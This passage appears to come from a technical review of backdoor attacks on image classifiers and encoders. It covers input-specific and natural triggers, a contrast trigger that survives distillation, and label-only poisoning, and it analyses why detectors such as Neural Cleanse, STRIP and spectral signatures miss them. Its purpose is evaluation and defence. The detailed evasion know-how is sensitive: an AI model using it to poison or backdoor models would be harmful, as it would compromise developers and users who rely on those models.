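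s(e′(G(x)), e′(r)) + λ₁ · s(e′(r), e(r)) + λ₂ · s(e′(x), e(x))

where s measures how similar two sets of features are and r is a reference picture of the target class, such as a truck. The first term gives pictures with triggers features like the truck's. The second keeps the truck's own features where they were, and the third does the same for clean pictures. A classifier that has learned to recognise trucks from these features should then call any picture with a trigger a truck.

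The attacker doesn't need the developer's training data, but has to know the task and the target class in advance. The results depended heavily on the task. The table's clean-encoder columns show how often the triggers worked without a backdoor and how accurate the classifier was. STL-10 is a set of object photographs similar to CIFAR-10.

| Encoder's training pictures | Classifier's pictures | Success | Success, clean encoder | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, clean encoder |
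|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 96.57% | 8.61% | 76.28% | 76.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 65.19% | 4.83% | 64.92% | 81.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 24.41% | 20.98% | 55.98% | 61.72% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.28% | 10.02% | 84.97% | 87.36% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 67.16% | 3.68% | 70.54% | 76.83% |
| STL-10 | House numbers | 27.82% | 19.18% | 50.62% | 54.72% |

The attack worked well when the encoder and the classifier both used object photographs. On house numbers it hardly worked. Its success rates were 24% and 28%, but the target was the most common digit, and a clean encoder already gave rates of 19% to 21%. On traffic signs, one backdoored encoder also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 17 points, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the attack maintains accuracy.

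BadEncoder, an older attack that uses a fixed white square, did better in five of the six cases. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 99.14% of the time on house numbers, so the encoder's poor representation of digits can't alone explain why the hidden string failed. A faint trigger may be harder to associate with features so different from those the encoder originally learned.

These results also don't show that one trigger generator works for every task. The researchers found that different tasks suited triggers of different strengths, so they trained a stronger generator for STL-10 and weaker ones for traffic signs and house numbers.

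The attacker also needed control of the encoder's weights. When the researchers only added pictures with hidden strings to the unlabelled training data, as Li and colleagues' attacker would, the success rate was 11.62%, close to the 8.61% for a clean encoder. They explain that without labels, nothing in the training data connects the trigger to the target class.

### From one training trigger to different ones later

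In the tests so far, the same generator supplied the triggers used during and after training. *Lilith*, from July 2026, examines when a backdoor learned from one trigger will also respond to triggers that were not in the training data. The attacker adds the same training trigger, called the anchor, to every poisoned picture. The later triggers are different patterns, but each is also the same for every picture, so none of the triggers is input-specific.

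Whether a trigger generator works on other models and data depends on distances between features. Let m be the amount by which the target label's score exceeds the next highest at the average features of pictures with the anchor. If moving one unit through feature space changes any label's score by at most L, then moving a distance d from this average lowers the target label's score by at most Ld and raises a rival's by at most Ld. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2Ld, and the target label keeps the highest score as long as d is less than m / (2L).

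For a new trigger, let a be the distance between its average features and the anchor's. Let r be the radius around the new average that contains all but a share δ of the pictures. If

a + r < m / (2L)

then the new trigger succeeds on at least a share 1 − δ of pictures. For example, if m is 6 and L is 1, the limit is 3. A new trigger with a = 1.2 whose features lie within r = 1.5 of their average for 95% of pictures has a total of 2.7, so it must work at least 95% of the time. With a = 2, the total is 3.5 and the guarantee disappears, although the trigger might still work.

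An attacker should therefore choose an anchor with a large margin and later triggers whose features stay close to it. But the attacker can't see the victim's features, so they have to measure both on a surrogate. The guarantee applies to the victim only if the ratio 2L(a + r) / m isn't much larger there than in the surrogate, which the attacker can't check. *Lilith* also doesn't calculate L for the networks as a whole, so its experiments test whether the conditions are useful for choosing triggers, not whether the guarantee holds for a particular model.

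Those experiments covered five datasets, five architectures and three poisoning rates. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the new triggers had an average success rate of at least 90.0% in all 25 combinations of dataset and architecture, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. At 1%, the success rate ranged from 92.9% to 99.9% and was at most 3.5 points below the anchor's.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how much the choice of new triggers matters. Every group in the table except the last differs from the anchor only along a limited set of directions, called a subspace.

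| New triggers | Success |
|---|---|
| The anchor itself, for comparison | 99.5% |
| From a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random, but only those with features close to the anchor's | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread through the subspace | 91.4% |
| Random within the subspace | 75.0% |
| Outside the subspace | 10.1% |

With ten classes, 10.1% is no better than chance, so the backdoor doesn't respond to just any change. Selecting random triggers by their features raised success by 18.5 points, which supports the theory. But the evenly spread triggers did almost as well, although the paper lists only a size limit for them and no selection by features. Staying near the anchor in a suitable set of directions may be enough for most triggers to work.

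Abad and colleagues also found alternative triggers, but they searched the backdoored model separately for each picture. The attacker in *Lilith* has no access to that model and prepares patterns that work on many pictures. The same distances could describe input-specific triggers, since r measures how much the features vary from picture to picture, but these experiments don't test that.

### Models that have not trained on the generator's pictures

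Yin and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of their noise from the effect of the backdoor. They built the feature-migrating noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate, added it to ImageNet100 images, and tested clean models on those images. The noise produced the intended label 29.72% of the time on VGG-19 and 27.28% on DenseNet-121. After training on poisoned data, the same two architectures had attack success rates of 99.34% and 99.46%.

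Most of the attack's success therefore depends on poisoning. But with 100 classes, a trigger with no effect would succeed only about 1% of the time, so even without poisoning the noise had considerable influence on models it was not built for. Hidden-string triggers had no such influence in the *GhostEncoder* tests. With a clean encoder, they succeeded on object photographs 8.61% and 10.02% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

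Tao and colleagues' DECK also works on models that have not trained on its pictures, but only because it fits its normalisation and transformation layers to each model. It reuses an encoder and decoder that don't depend on the target label, and uses the gradients of the model under examination to search for everything that does. An attacker without access to the victim model can't run that search on it, so Yin and colleagues' attacker fits the noise to a surrogate model and relies on poisoned data to compensate for not fitting it to the victim.

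## Can features that models already rely on serve as triggers?

DECK's search doesn't need poisoned data, so it can also look for triggers in a classifier trained on clean data without tampering. Such a trigger is called a natural backdoor. It is a single transformation, fitted once, that makes the classifier give most images of one class another label. "Natural" refers to the origin of the weakness, not to how the image looks.

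Some attackers plant a backdoor whose trigger is a property that ordinary photographs already have, such as high contrast. They can then poison a dataset by changing only its labels.

### Fish that become birds

Tao and colleagues ran DECK on a normally trained ImageNet classifier from a public repository. They found one transformation that made the model label 96% of the fish pictures in the validation set as a bird. If the fish belong to one class, that is 48 of the 50 validation pictures in the class. A second transformation made the model label the fish as kangaroos.

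DECK mainly changed the colours of the fish pictures, and the new colours resembled those in photographs of the target class. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to such low-level features. For example, if most training photographs of a bird have a green background, the model can use green as a clue to the label, and may then classify a greenish fish picture as the bird.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a visual comparison of a few pictures. DECK can change texture as well as colour, so colour may be only part of the cause. A direct test would give each fish picture the average colour and contrast of the bird pictures and change nothing else. If far fewer than 96% of the pictures changed label, the model must also be responding to something else.

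### How far apart are two classes?

Class distance puts a number on this weakness. For a move from class i to class j, DECK measures it as

d(i→j) = smallest result of three searches, each giving the average of MSE(e(x), e(x̂)) over pictures x of class i

Here e is the ImageNet encoder, and x̂ is picture x with the trigger. Each search starts from 100 random validation pictures of class i and looks for a trigger that makes the model classify 90% of them as class j. The distance from fish to bird can differ from the distance from bird to fish, so a model with ten classes has 90 distances and needs 270 searches.

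The result is an upper limit, because a search may miss a smaller change that works. This seems to have happened in Tao and colleagues' experiments. On a ResNet-32 trained on house numbers, DECK found an average distance of 36.40, while a search restricted to photo filters found 23.30. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, DECK found the smaller distance, 22.62 against 39.04. If both searches used the same feature scale, DECK missed smaller changes in the house-number model. A larger class distance could therefore mean that triggers have become rarer or that DECK has become worse at finding them.

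Many scanners flag a model as possibly backdoored if an unusually small change moves pictures into one class, but equally small changes can do this in clean models. Tao and colleagues compared the fish pictures, which came from a clean model, with pictures from two ImageNet models poisoned with photo filters. Most of the filtered pictures were at least about as far from their originals as the fish pictures, the first of which was 19.97 away. A cut-off that flagged the poisoned models would therefore also have flagged the clean one.

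The comparison is slightly unfair to scanners. It compares a filter the attacker chose with the smallest change a search could find, but the poisoned models may also respond to changes much smaller than their filters. Running the same search on both poisoned and clean models would be a better test.

### Natural triggers in 56 clean models

A larger 2022 study by Tao, Wang and colleagues, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, suggests that the fish case is not unusual. They used 20 types of planted backdoor as templates and searched for natural triggers of the same form in 56 normally trained models they had downloaded: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches.

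A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it was compared with, and some were much smaller. In a clean VGG-16, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign one label to 93.82% of the full ImageNet validation set. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%.

The table gives average success rates on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. The middle column averages each model's highest rate among five or six target labels, so the rate for a typical target would probably be lower.

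| Form of trigger | Any class to the target | One class to another |
|---|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Hidden string (Li and colleagues) | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| DFST | 89.78% | 96.64% |
| Patch | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Patch whose pattern and place vary | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Reflection | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
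| Photo filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| WaNet | 31.50% | 44.50% |

The names describe the form and size of the change, not how it works. A clean model has never learned to associate a hidden string with a label. For that row, the search used a generator much like DECK's to look for any change that covered the whole picture and kept the total pixel difference small.

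The first row is also less alarming than it looks, because it may not show a backdoor. The study's definition requires that people still see the original class, which is doubtful when half the picture shows an aeroplane.

WaNet is the clearest exception. Tao and colleagues explain that its fine twists don't occur in real photographs, so a clean model can't have learned to associate them with a class. A weak search could have given the same result, but they had first tested their searches on poisoned models and found triggers that worked at least 89% of the time for every image attack in the table.

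The study also found a kind of trigger that none of the 20 templates used. It makes a fixed change to a picture's frequencies, mostly the high ones, and leaves a pattern like raindrops or ripples. It succeeded 89.40% of the time on average on 20 clean models.

### Do the triggers come from the data?

If natural backdoors come from the training data, models that learned from the same data should share them. To test this, Tao and colleagues fitted triggers to three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a pervasive trigger meant to work on every class, still changed the classification of about half the pictures on three of the five models. None of these models had trained on poisoned data, whereas most transfer results for planted triggers depend on poisoning the new model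 too.

Triggers fitted to two models from a single family, such as ResNet, were usually less effective on other families. Training settings made less difference than architecture. A smaller batch size lowered success by about 20 points, but most triggers still worked at least half the time.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause. The transfer results fit this, but every model in the test had learned from CIFAR-10, so the experiment did not vary the dataset. A better test would train the same architectures on different photographs of the same ten classes. If the data is responsible, the old triggers should mostly fail on the new models.

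### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

Natural backdoors have caused false alarms in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams try to separate poisoned models from clean ones. In the second round, many teams flagged large numbers of clean models. For the fourth round, the organisers trained the clean models on adversarial examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, but the leading scanner still flagged 14 clean models.

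Tao and colleagues hardened those 14 models with DECK and ran the scanner again. It flagged none of them and detected as many poisoned models as before. The hardened models lost 0.10% of their accuracy on average.

This supports the view that natural backdoors caused the false alarms. It doesn't give scanner users a ready solution, because Tao and colleagues already knew which models were clean. Users who didn't know would have to harden every model, which would also remove planted backdoors. The models might then be safer to use, but users could no longer tell from a scan which ones an attacker had poisoned.

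Tao and colleagues instead propose that publishers harden their models before release. Clean models would then have large class distances, and a backdoor planted later would stand out. This could protect a trusted publisher's model from later tampering, but an attacker who publishes a model has no reason to harden it.

### Contrast as a trigger

*INK* (Liu, Yi et al., 2023) plants a backdoor whose trigger already exists in ordinary photographs. The backdoor is meant to survive distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A developer might train the teacher on a large dataset of uncertain origin and then train the student on a smaller, trusted one. If the trigger were a yellow square, no trusted picture would contain it, so the teacher would behave normally on all of them and the student would never learn the backdoor.

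INK uses the variance of a picture's grey values, which is a measure of contrast:

S(x) = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ (g_k − ḡ)²

Here g_k is the average of the red, green and blue values at pixel k, and ḡ is the mean of g_k over all n pixels. A picture carries the trigger if its variance is above a threshold. Some trusted photographs will exceed the threshold by chance, so the teacher gives them the target label and the student learns to do the same.

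The attack has two versions. INK-I changes the labels of high-variance training images to the target label. INK-L keeps the labels correct and alters images of the target class. It first disturbs their usual features, so that the model learns less from those features, and then adds the variance trigger.

To use the backdoor, the attacker has to raise a picture's variance, and the simplest way would be to increase the contrast. Moving every pixel 20% further from the mean multiplies the variance by 1.2², or 1.44. If the grey values have a standard deviation of 50, the mean squared error is (0.2 × 50)² = 100, which gives a PSNR of about 28 dB. The change would be measurable, but many people would take it for an ordinary photo adjustment.

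After distillation, INK still succeeded more than 98% of the time, compared with an average of 1.4% for earlier attacks. But because the trigger also occurs in ordinary photographs, clean pictures above the threshold get the target label too, which lowers clean accuracy. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but leaves fewer trusted pictures from which the student can learn the backdoor.

A defender might be able to exploit this by comparing the teacher's outputs with the trusted pictures' correct labels. If the teacher's mistakes are mostly on high-contrast pictures and mostly give the same label, something is probably wrong with the teacher.

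Liu and colleagues also argue that the trigger survives common image changes. Flipping a picture does leave its variance unchanged. They say the same of "clipping", but if they mean cropping, this is wrong, because a picture of dark ground under a bright sky loses most of its variance when cropped to just the sky.

For rotation, which can leave black corners, they derive a lower limit on the new variance. But black corners can also raise it. If a share r of the pixels turns black and the rest keep their mean and variance, the new variance is approximately

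(1 − r) · S + r · (1 − r) · ḡ²

With S = 2,500, ḡ = 128 and r = 0.1, this is 2,250 + 1,475 = 3,725, almost 50% more than S. Rotating a clean picture could therefore trigger the backdoor by accident.

### Letting a generator choose the feature

Other clean-image attacks, which change training labels but not pictures, have a similar problem. If the chosen feature is common, many clean test pictures also have it, and the model misclassifies them. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods often lost more than 8 percentage points of clean accuracy to exceed a 50% success rate. The paper's attack, GCB, looks for a feature that a model can learn from very few wrong labels. The paper assumes the attacker is a hired annotator who can see the pictures but change only their labels.

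GCB trains three networks. The generator G takes a picture x, its correct label y and a switch c that is either 0 or 1, and returns a new picture x̂. The discriminator D tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The recogniser Q tries to work out from x̂ whether the switch was 0 or 1. The objective is

min over G, Q; max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ · E[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

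The first two terms push the generator towards realistic pictures, and the last rewards it for making the switch's two settings easy to tell apart from the pictures. The switch is set at random, independently of the class, and all three networks receive the label. This encourages the generator to use the switch for something that varies within a class, such as the background colour.

The attacker then applies the recogniser to the real training pictures and gives each a score:

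s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y)

The attacker gives the target label to the highest-scoring pictures from outside the target class. Later, the attacker sets the switch to 1 and uses the generator to add the same feature to any picture.

Xu and colleagues give a simple bound on how well this should work. Let δ be the victim model's error in giving the target label to real pictures like those the attacker relabelled. Let ε be the total variation distance between those pictures and the generated ones, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two groups give to any event. Then

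attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε

If δ is 3% and ε is 5%, the attack must succeed at least 92% of the time. ε is hard to measure for photographs, so the bound is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting the attack's success rate.

On CIFAR-10, GCB succeeded 97.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Xu and colleagues relabelled only 0.5% of the images outside the target class, or about 225 of 45,000. If the same share of clean test images had the trigger feature and the model misclassified all of them, accuracy would fall by about 0.45 points, so a small loss is expected. An attacker who could see only 10% of the training data still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

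GCB did less well when pictures could have several labels. On one such dataset, VOC07, it succeeded 67.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an older attack called CIB. But CIB hurt performance on the class it attacked much more, with a mean average precision of 74.8%, compared with 93.5% for GCB.

GCB also has an advantage over the autoencoder attacks, whose victims may have learned the autoencoder's mark instead of the intended trigger. A GCB victim trains only on original photographs, so it can't have learned the generator's mark from the poisoned data. However, the generator needs the picture's true label. An attacker who chooses the picture will usually know the label, but Xu and colleagues did not test the attack with estimated labels.

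GCB and the fish example use existing features in opposite ways. DECK looks for a change that a clean model already treats as evidence for the target class. GCB looks for one that should have little effect on a clean model's answer, and training on wrong labels then makes the model respond to it. By this measure, GCB and INK are ordinary planted backdoors, although INK's full title calls it "natural".

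### Backdoor or universal adversarial example?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a model trained without tampering misclassify most pictures. A natural backdoor also exploits such a model and works on many pictures. If the definition of a backdoor requires tampering, the fish-to-bird transformation is a universal adversarial example rather than a backdoor.

Tao and colleagues prefer a definition of backdoors that does not depend on where the weakness came from. They compare such a weakness to a software vulnerability, which needs fixing whether a programmer left it by mistake or on purpose. They also list differences between backdoors and universal perturbations, which have no chosen target label, change pixels only within a small limit and must be invisible. These differences mostly concern what the search for a trigger is allowed to do, and adding a target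 label or allowing larger changes would not turn an accidental weakness into a planted one.

Natural backdoors and adversarial vulnerability probably overlap without being identical, since adversarial training has mixed effects on natural backdoors. In the DECK experiments, the average class distance over five combinations of dataset and architecture was 38.12 for adversarially trained models, compared with 26.24 for normally trained ones. In the larger study, adversarial training at one strength cut the success of a pervasive natural trigger on ImageNet to 20%, but at a higher strength the search found one that worked 60% of the time.

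The name matters most when someone has to interpret a scanner's alarm. A natural backdoor is a good reason to distrust a model's answers on altered pictures, but it is not evidence that anyone poisoned the model. A scanner that reports natural and planted backdoors under one name could lead a company to accuse an honest supplier.

Planted and natural backdoors also call for different precautions. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can use its trigger without seeing the finished model, but an attacker looking for a natural backdoor needs that model or similar ones trained on the same data. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes natural backdoors harder to find, though the transfer results suggest that it won't stop an attacker who can train a substitute. Removing poisoned examples and retraining should get rid of a planted backdoor, but a natural one may well come back because the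 clean photographs that produced it are still in the training set.

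## Which detection methods miss input-specific triggers, and why?

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the trained model, the training images, or each input the deployed model receives. The best-known detectors date from 2018 to 2020 and rely on properties of simple triggers, such as being small, staying in one place, or working on any image. Li and colleagues argue that working on any image is the most important of these properties, and that these detectors fail when each image has its own trigger.

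Most input-specific triggers are also faint and cover the whole image, though, and either property can defeat the same detectors. Li and colleagues' face triggers help separate these causes because they worked on almost any face. If a detector misses them, the reason can't be that each trigger works only on its own image.

### Searching for one small pattern

Neural Cleanse scans a finished model with the help of some clean images. For each label y, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that move images of all classes to that label, and it keeps the mask as small as possible:

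min over m, p: Σ ℓ(f(x · (1 − m) + p · m), y) + λ · Σ |m|

If an attacker has planted a small patch, the target label needs a much smaller mask than the other labels do. The scanner measures this with an anomaly index, which is the distance of a label's mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. Suppose the median mask covers 80 pixels, the median distance is 10, and one label needs only 20 pixels. Its index is 60 / 14.8, or about 4. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. (Doan and colleagues print this rule the wrong way round in the *LIRA* paper, but they read their results correctly.)

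An input-specific trigger can make this test fail in two ways. If the triggers are exclusive, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack, there may be no single pattern to find. If the trigger covers the whole image, a pattern may exist but need a large mask, which may be the case for Li and colleagues' face triggers. A mask that blends a faint pattern into a whole image of 224 × 224 pixels, with the value 0.1 everywhere, adds up to about 5,018. The mask for the 20 × 20 square that Li and colleagues used as a comparison adds up to 400. The target label would then not need an unusually small mask, so it would not stand out.

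Results on fixed triggers suggest that trigger size also matters. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) finds that some classic scanners do poorly on a sine-wave pattern that covers the image, and attributes this to the scanners relying on triggers being small.

The attack papers report the following results for Neural Cleanse:

- Li and colleagues found a lower anomaly index for the hidden string than for a patch or a blended square. For the patch and the square, the scanner reconstructed something like the real trigger in the correct corner. For the hidden string, it produced a meaningless pattern.
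- *LIRA* stayed below the threshold on four datasets. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, its index was even lower than the clean model's.
- On ImageNet, all three versions of the denoising-autoencoder attack by Wang and colleagues had a lower index than the clean model, while the patch, the blended pattern and the stripes had a higher one.
- On celebrity faces, Neural Cleanse flagged Wang and colleagues' models, but it also flagged the clean model, so this test decides nothing.

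More recent attacks also pass, including *DSBA* (2026), which plants changing triggers in encoders that learn from unlabelled images. The classifiers built on these encoders all had an index below 2. DECREE, a scanner designed for encoders, also looks for an unusually small trigger. It missed the *DSBA* encoders because every trigger it found in them was above its size limit.

DF-TND, another scanner that Li and colleagues tested, applies a universal adversarial attack to the model and checks whether one label's score rises much more than the others. They tuned its settings to give it the best chance against their attack, which is unusual in this literature. Even so, the target label's score didn't rise the most on either dataset.

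### Mixing and brightening the input

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It lays a suspicious image over many clean ones and looks at the predictions for the mixed images. A mixture of a dog and a ship might come out as either, or as something else. But if the dog carries a strong patch, the model keeps giving the target label. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

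Here p_c is the probability of class c. Low entropy suggests a trigger. The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and about 3.3 bits if ten classes are equally likely.

Doan and colleagues explain why STRIP fails against *LIRA*. The generator g makes a trigger for a particular image, so the right trigger for a mixture of x₁ and x₂ would be g(x₁ + x₂), which the mixture doesn't contain. This is plausible for exclusive triggers, but *LIRA*'s need not be exclusive. They are also extremely faint. If STRIP gives both images equal weight, a change of 1.3 grey levels shrinks to about 0.6, and a fixed trigger that faint might disappear as well. For the face triggers of Li and colleagues, too, the more likely explanation is that the second image's detail obscures them.

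Triggered images had about the same entropy as clean ones for *LIRA* and the denoising autoencoder, and Li and colleagues found higher entropy for the hidden string than for the two fixed triggers. These comparisons plot the entropy scores without reporting detection or false-positive rates, so we can't determine from them how many triggered images STRIP would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate.

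Other detectors change the input or the network differently and check whether the prediction stays the same. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values. For an image x with an added trigger r, multiplying by k gives

k · (x + r) = k · x + k · r

SCALE-UP, which multiplies an image's pixel values, does much better than STRIP against the hidden string. This may be because multiplying preserves the trigger's strength relative to the image, while STRIP weakens it by mixing in another picture. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, found that SCALE-UP caught 92.5% of poisoned images but also flagged 21.2% of clean ones.

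SCALE-UP multiplies pixel values, which can't exceed 255, so it may damage the trigger in bright areas. IBD-PSC avoids this limit by amplifying values inside the network. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rate IBD-PSC among the most effective detectors of recent years but say it struggles when a trigger works only on images from certain classes. Both methods did little better than guessing against *Lilith*, whose triggers are the same for every image, so an attack doesn't have to be input-specific to defeat consistency tests.

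### Looking for the trigger's location

SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM to produce a heat map of the areas that most influenced a prediction. A patch usually shows up as a hot spot. SentiNet then checks whether the same kind of region dominates the prediction on other images.

This method can fail when a trigger is pervasive, because it has no single location, or exclusive, because it would not work on another image. In tests by Li and colleagues, the heat maps highlighted the patch and the blended square but not the hidden string. Wang and colleagues found that heat maps for their triggers resembled those of clean images, and Doan and colleagues found almost no difference for *LIRA*.

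Grad-CAM can still reveal a trigger that covers the whole image. Wang and colleagues' blended pattern and stripes both did, yet their heat maps clearly differed from those of clean images. The denoising autoencoder's changes may be harder to detect because they follow the edges and textures that the model already uses.

All three papers show heat maps for a few example images. A full test would also run SentiNet's second step and count the triggered images it catches and the clean images it rejects.

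### Separating poisoned images in feature space

A defender who has the training data can train a model on it and look at the features of all images with the same label. If the label is "fish", the real fish should form one group, and the dogs and cars that carry the trigger and were relabelled as fish should form another.

Activation clustering reduces the features to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. An unusually small or clearly separate cluster is suspicious. Spectral signatures instead finds the direction v in which the features vary most, and gives each image the score

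s_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

where h_i is the image's feature vector and h̄ is the class average. The defender removes the images with the highest scores.

Both methods work only if the trigger moves the features far enough to stand out from the ordinary variation between, say, goldfish and sharks, and faint triggers often don't. The table gives results from *RPP* for training sets with classes of equal size. "Detected" is the share of poisoned images the method caught, and "false alarms" is the share of clean images it flagged.

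| Method | Patch: detected / false alarms | Hidden string: detected / false alarms | WaNet: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 45.5% / 4.2% | 59.6% / 8.8% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 51.2% / 7.0% | 23.1% / 10.6% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 95.2% / 11.0% | 92.6% / 9.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 92.5% / 21.2% | 84.2% / 19.9% |

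Confusion training adds clean images with wrong labels while the model trains. This makes ordinary images hard to learn, but the link between trigger and target label stays easy to learn, so the images the model still fits are suspicious. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's shape or position, and it caught the hidden-string trigger about as often as the patch trigger.

If 100 images in a training set of 10,000 carry the hidden string, then at the rates in the table, confusion training would catch 95 of them and discard about 1,090 clean images. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for a cleaner training set. Spectral signatures would discard only about 420 clean images but leave 54 or 55 poisoned ones in the set. At the resulting poisoning rate of nearly 0.6%, the hidden-string attack may still work about half the time.

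Li and colleagues had already reported that their attack defeats spectral signatures, which gave clean images unexpectedly high scores in their test. Their poisoning rate may explain this. They altered 10% of 100,000 ImageNet pictures in 200 classes and gave them all one label. If they drew these pictures evenly from all classes, the target class ended up with about 9,950 relabelled images and 500 original ones. The class average would then lie close to the poisoned images, making the clean ones the outliers. If the two groups differed only by a fixed shift, their distances from the average would be inversely proportional to their sizes, so the clean images would be 19.9 times further away and their squared scores about 400 times higher.

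Spectral signatures is meant for classes where poisoned images are the minority, so a patch at the same poisoning rate could have caused the same reversal. The *RPP* results are better evidence that the method works poorly against the hidden string itself.

A much simpler check, counting the labels, would also have exposed this attack. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) points out that this identifies the target class at a poisoning rate of 20%, because that class then holds about 28% of the training data (with ten equal classes, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28). In Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the target class would have about 10,450 images and every other class about 450. Even at a rate of 2%, the target class would have about 2,490 images and every other class about 490.

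Counting the images in each class is less useful when the classes already differ in size or when the attacker poisons very few images. It doesn't work against attacks that keep the correct labels, such as Yin and colleagues' attack, or when the attacker supplies a finished model.

### Detectors for changing triggers

Newer detectors mostly examine the trigger's effects inside the network rather than its appearance. The triggers differ in their pixels, but they all have to produce the same label, so their effects probably become more alike in the later layers.

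Beatrix, from 2022, checks which features are active together, because a trigger may leave each feature within its normal range but produce an unusual combination. For every pair of feature maps in a layer, it multiplies their values and adds up the results. It then compares the resulting table, called a Gram matrix, with those of clean images from the same class. In the *DSBA* tests, it caught more than 96.9% of the older BadEncoder attack, but its accuracy on *DSBA* itself was below 50%. It did little better than guessing against *Lilith*.

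At each layer, TED sorts a set of clean images by how close their features are to the input's, then records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A real cat should have other cats nearby in every layer. If a trigger makes the model classify a dog as a cat, the image will probably be near other dogs in many of the layers, so the nearest cat will be far down the list until the last layers.

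This test doesn't require a single trigger pattern or location, and its designers tried it on Nguyen and Tran's attack. It might even work well against *DEFEAT*, which keeps the hidden features close to those of clean images and so preserves the mismatch with the final label that TED measures.

Le and colleagues found that TED can miss triggered images because distances become similar in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a triggered image can lie far from all clean images yet still have one from the target class as its nearest neighbour. With fewer than 100 clean images on CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC was below 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also note that the triggers in TED's original tests were conspicuous.

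TED++, a version of TED, uses clean images to estimate how far each class normally spreads at each layer. Any input outside this range gets the worst possible rank, even if its nearest neighbour comes from the right class. The TED++ paper reports near-perfect detection with only five clean images per class, and an AUROC up to 14% above the next-best method.

SCR directly uses the idea that different triggers can have a shared effect. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, take the features h of a training image and imitate them as closely as possible with a weighted average of clean features h_j from the same class. They then keep what is left:

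r = h − Σ a_j · h_j, with a_j ≥ 0 and Σ a_j = 1

An image of an unusual fish may leave a large remainder r just because no clean fish image resembles it. SCR therefore looks for a direction u in which many images of a class deviate together, instead of judging images by the size of r. It flags a class if this shared shift is much larger than in the other classes. Within a flagged class, SCR treats an image as suspicious if its remainder extends far enough along u.

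Tests of SCR covered twelve attacks, including the hidden string and WaNet, on three datasets. On average, SCR detected more than 99.5% of poisoned images on each dataset, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean ones. SCR removes images only from flagged classes, so if it flags one class in ten, an overall false-alarm rate of 2% could mean losing a fifth of that class's clean images.

The method also needs trusted images (30 per class in these tests) and assumes a single target label. If an attacker gave every class its own target, as Nguyen & Tran and Doan et al. did in some experiments, all classes might show a large shift and none would stand out.

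DECK, which searches through feature changes, can also look for input-specific triggers in a trained model, but it finds them in clean models too, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack.

### Who chooses the tests?

Most evasion results come from the attacks' designers, who choose the detectors and usually run them with default settings. In 2024, Chen tested the semantic-feature attack against only two defences, Neural Cleanse and Februus, which looks for a local trigger. Chen also describes Neural Cleanse as designed for small, static triggers, so it was unlikely to find a trigger that is neither. Evading such a detector confirms that the trigger violates the detector's assumption, but it doesn't show that the attack is hard to detect.

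Detector designers have the opposite incentive, to show that attacks can be detected. *Lie Detector* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse, ABS, TED and three other methods do not consistently detect the hidden-string attack, while its own method detects every backdoored model with almost no false alarms. The comparison used three attacks, and these first results come from one network architecture.

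The choice of measure can also make a detector look better than it is. *Isolate Trigger* notes that many methods have high accuracy but miss most backdoors. If one class in ten is a target, a detector that flags nothing is right about 90% of the classes. *LoRA as Oracle* identifies the correct target class 86.7% of the time when 20% of the training data is poisoned. But ranking classes is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor, since every clean model also has a top-ranked class.

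Public benchmarks reduce some of these problems. BackdoorBench provides ready-made backdoored models and results for 15 defences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used it to test a new detector on seven attacks, including the hidden string and WaNet. The score, called DER, is usually defined as

DER = (1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy) / 2

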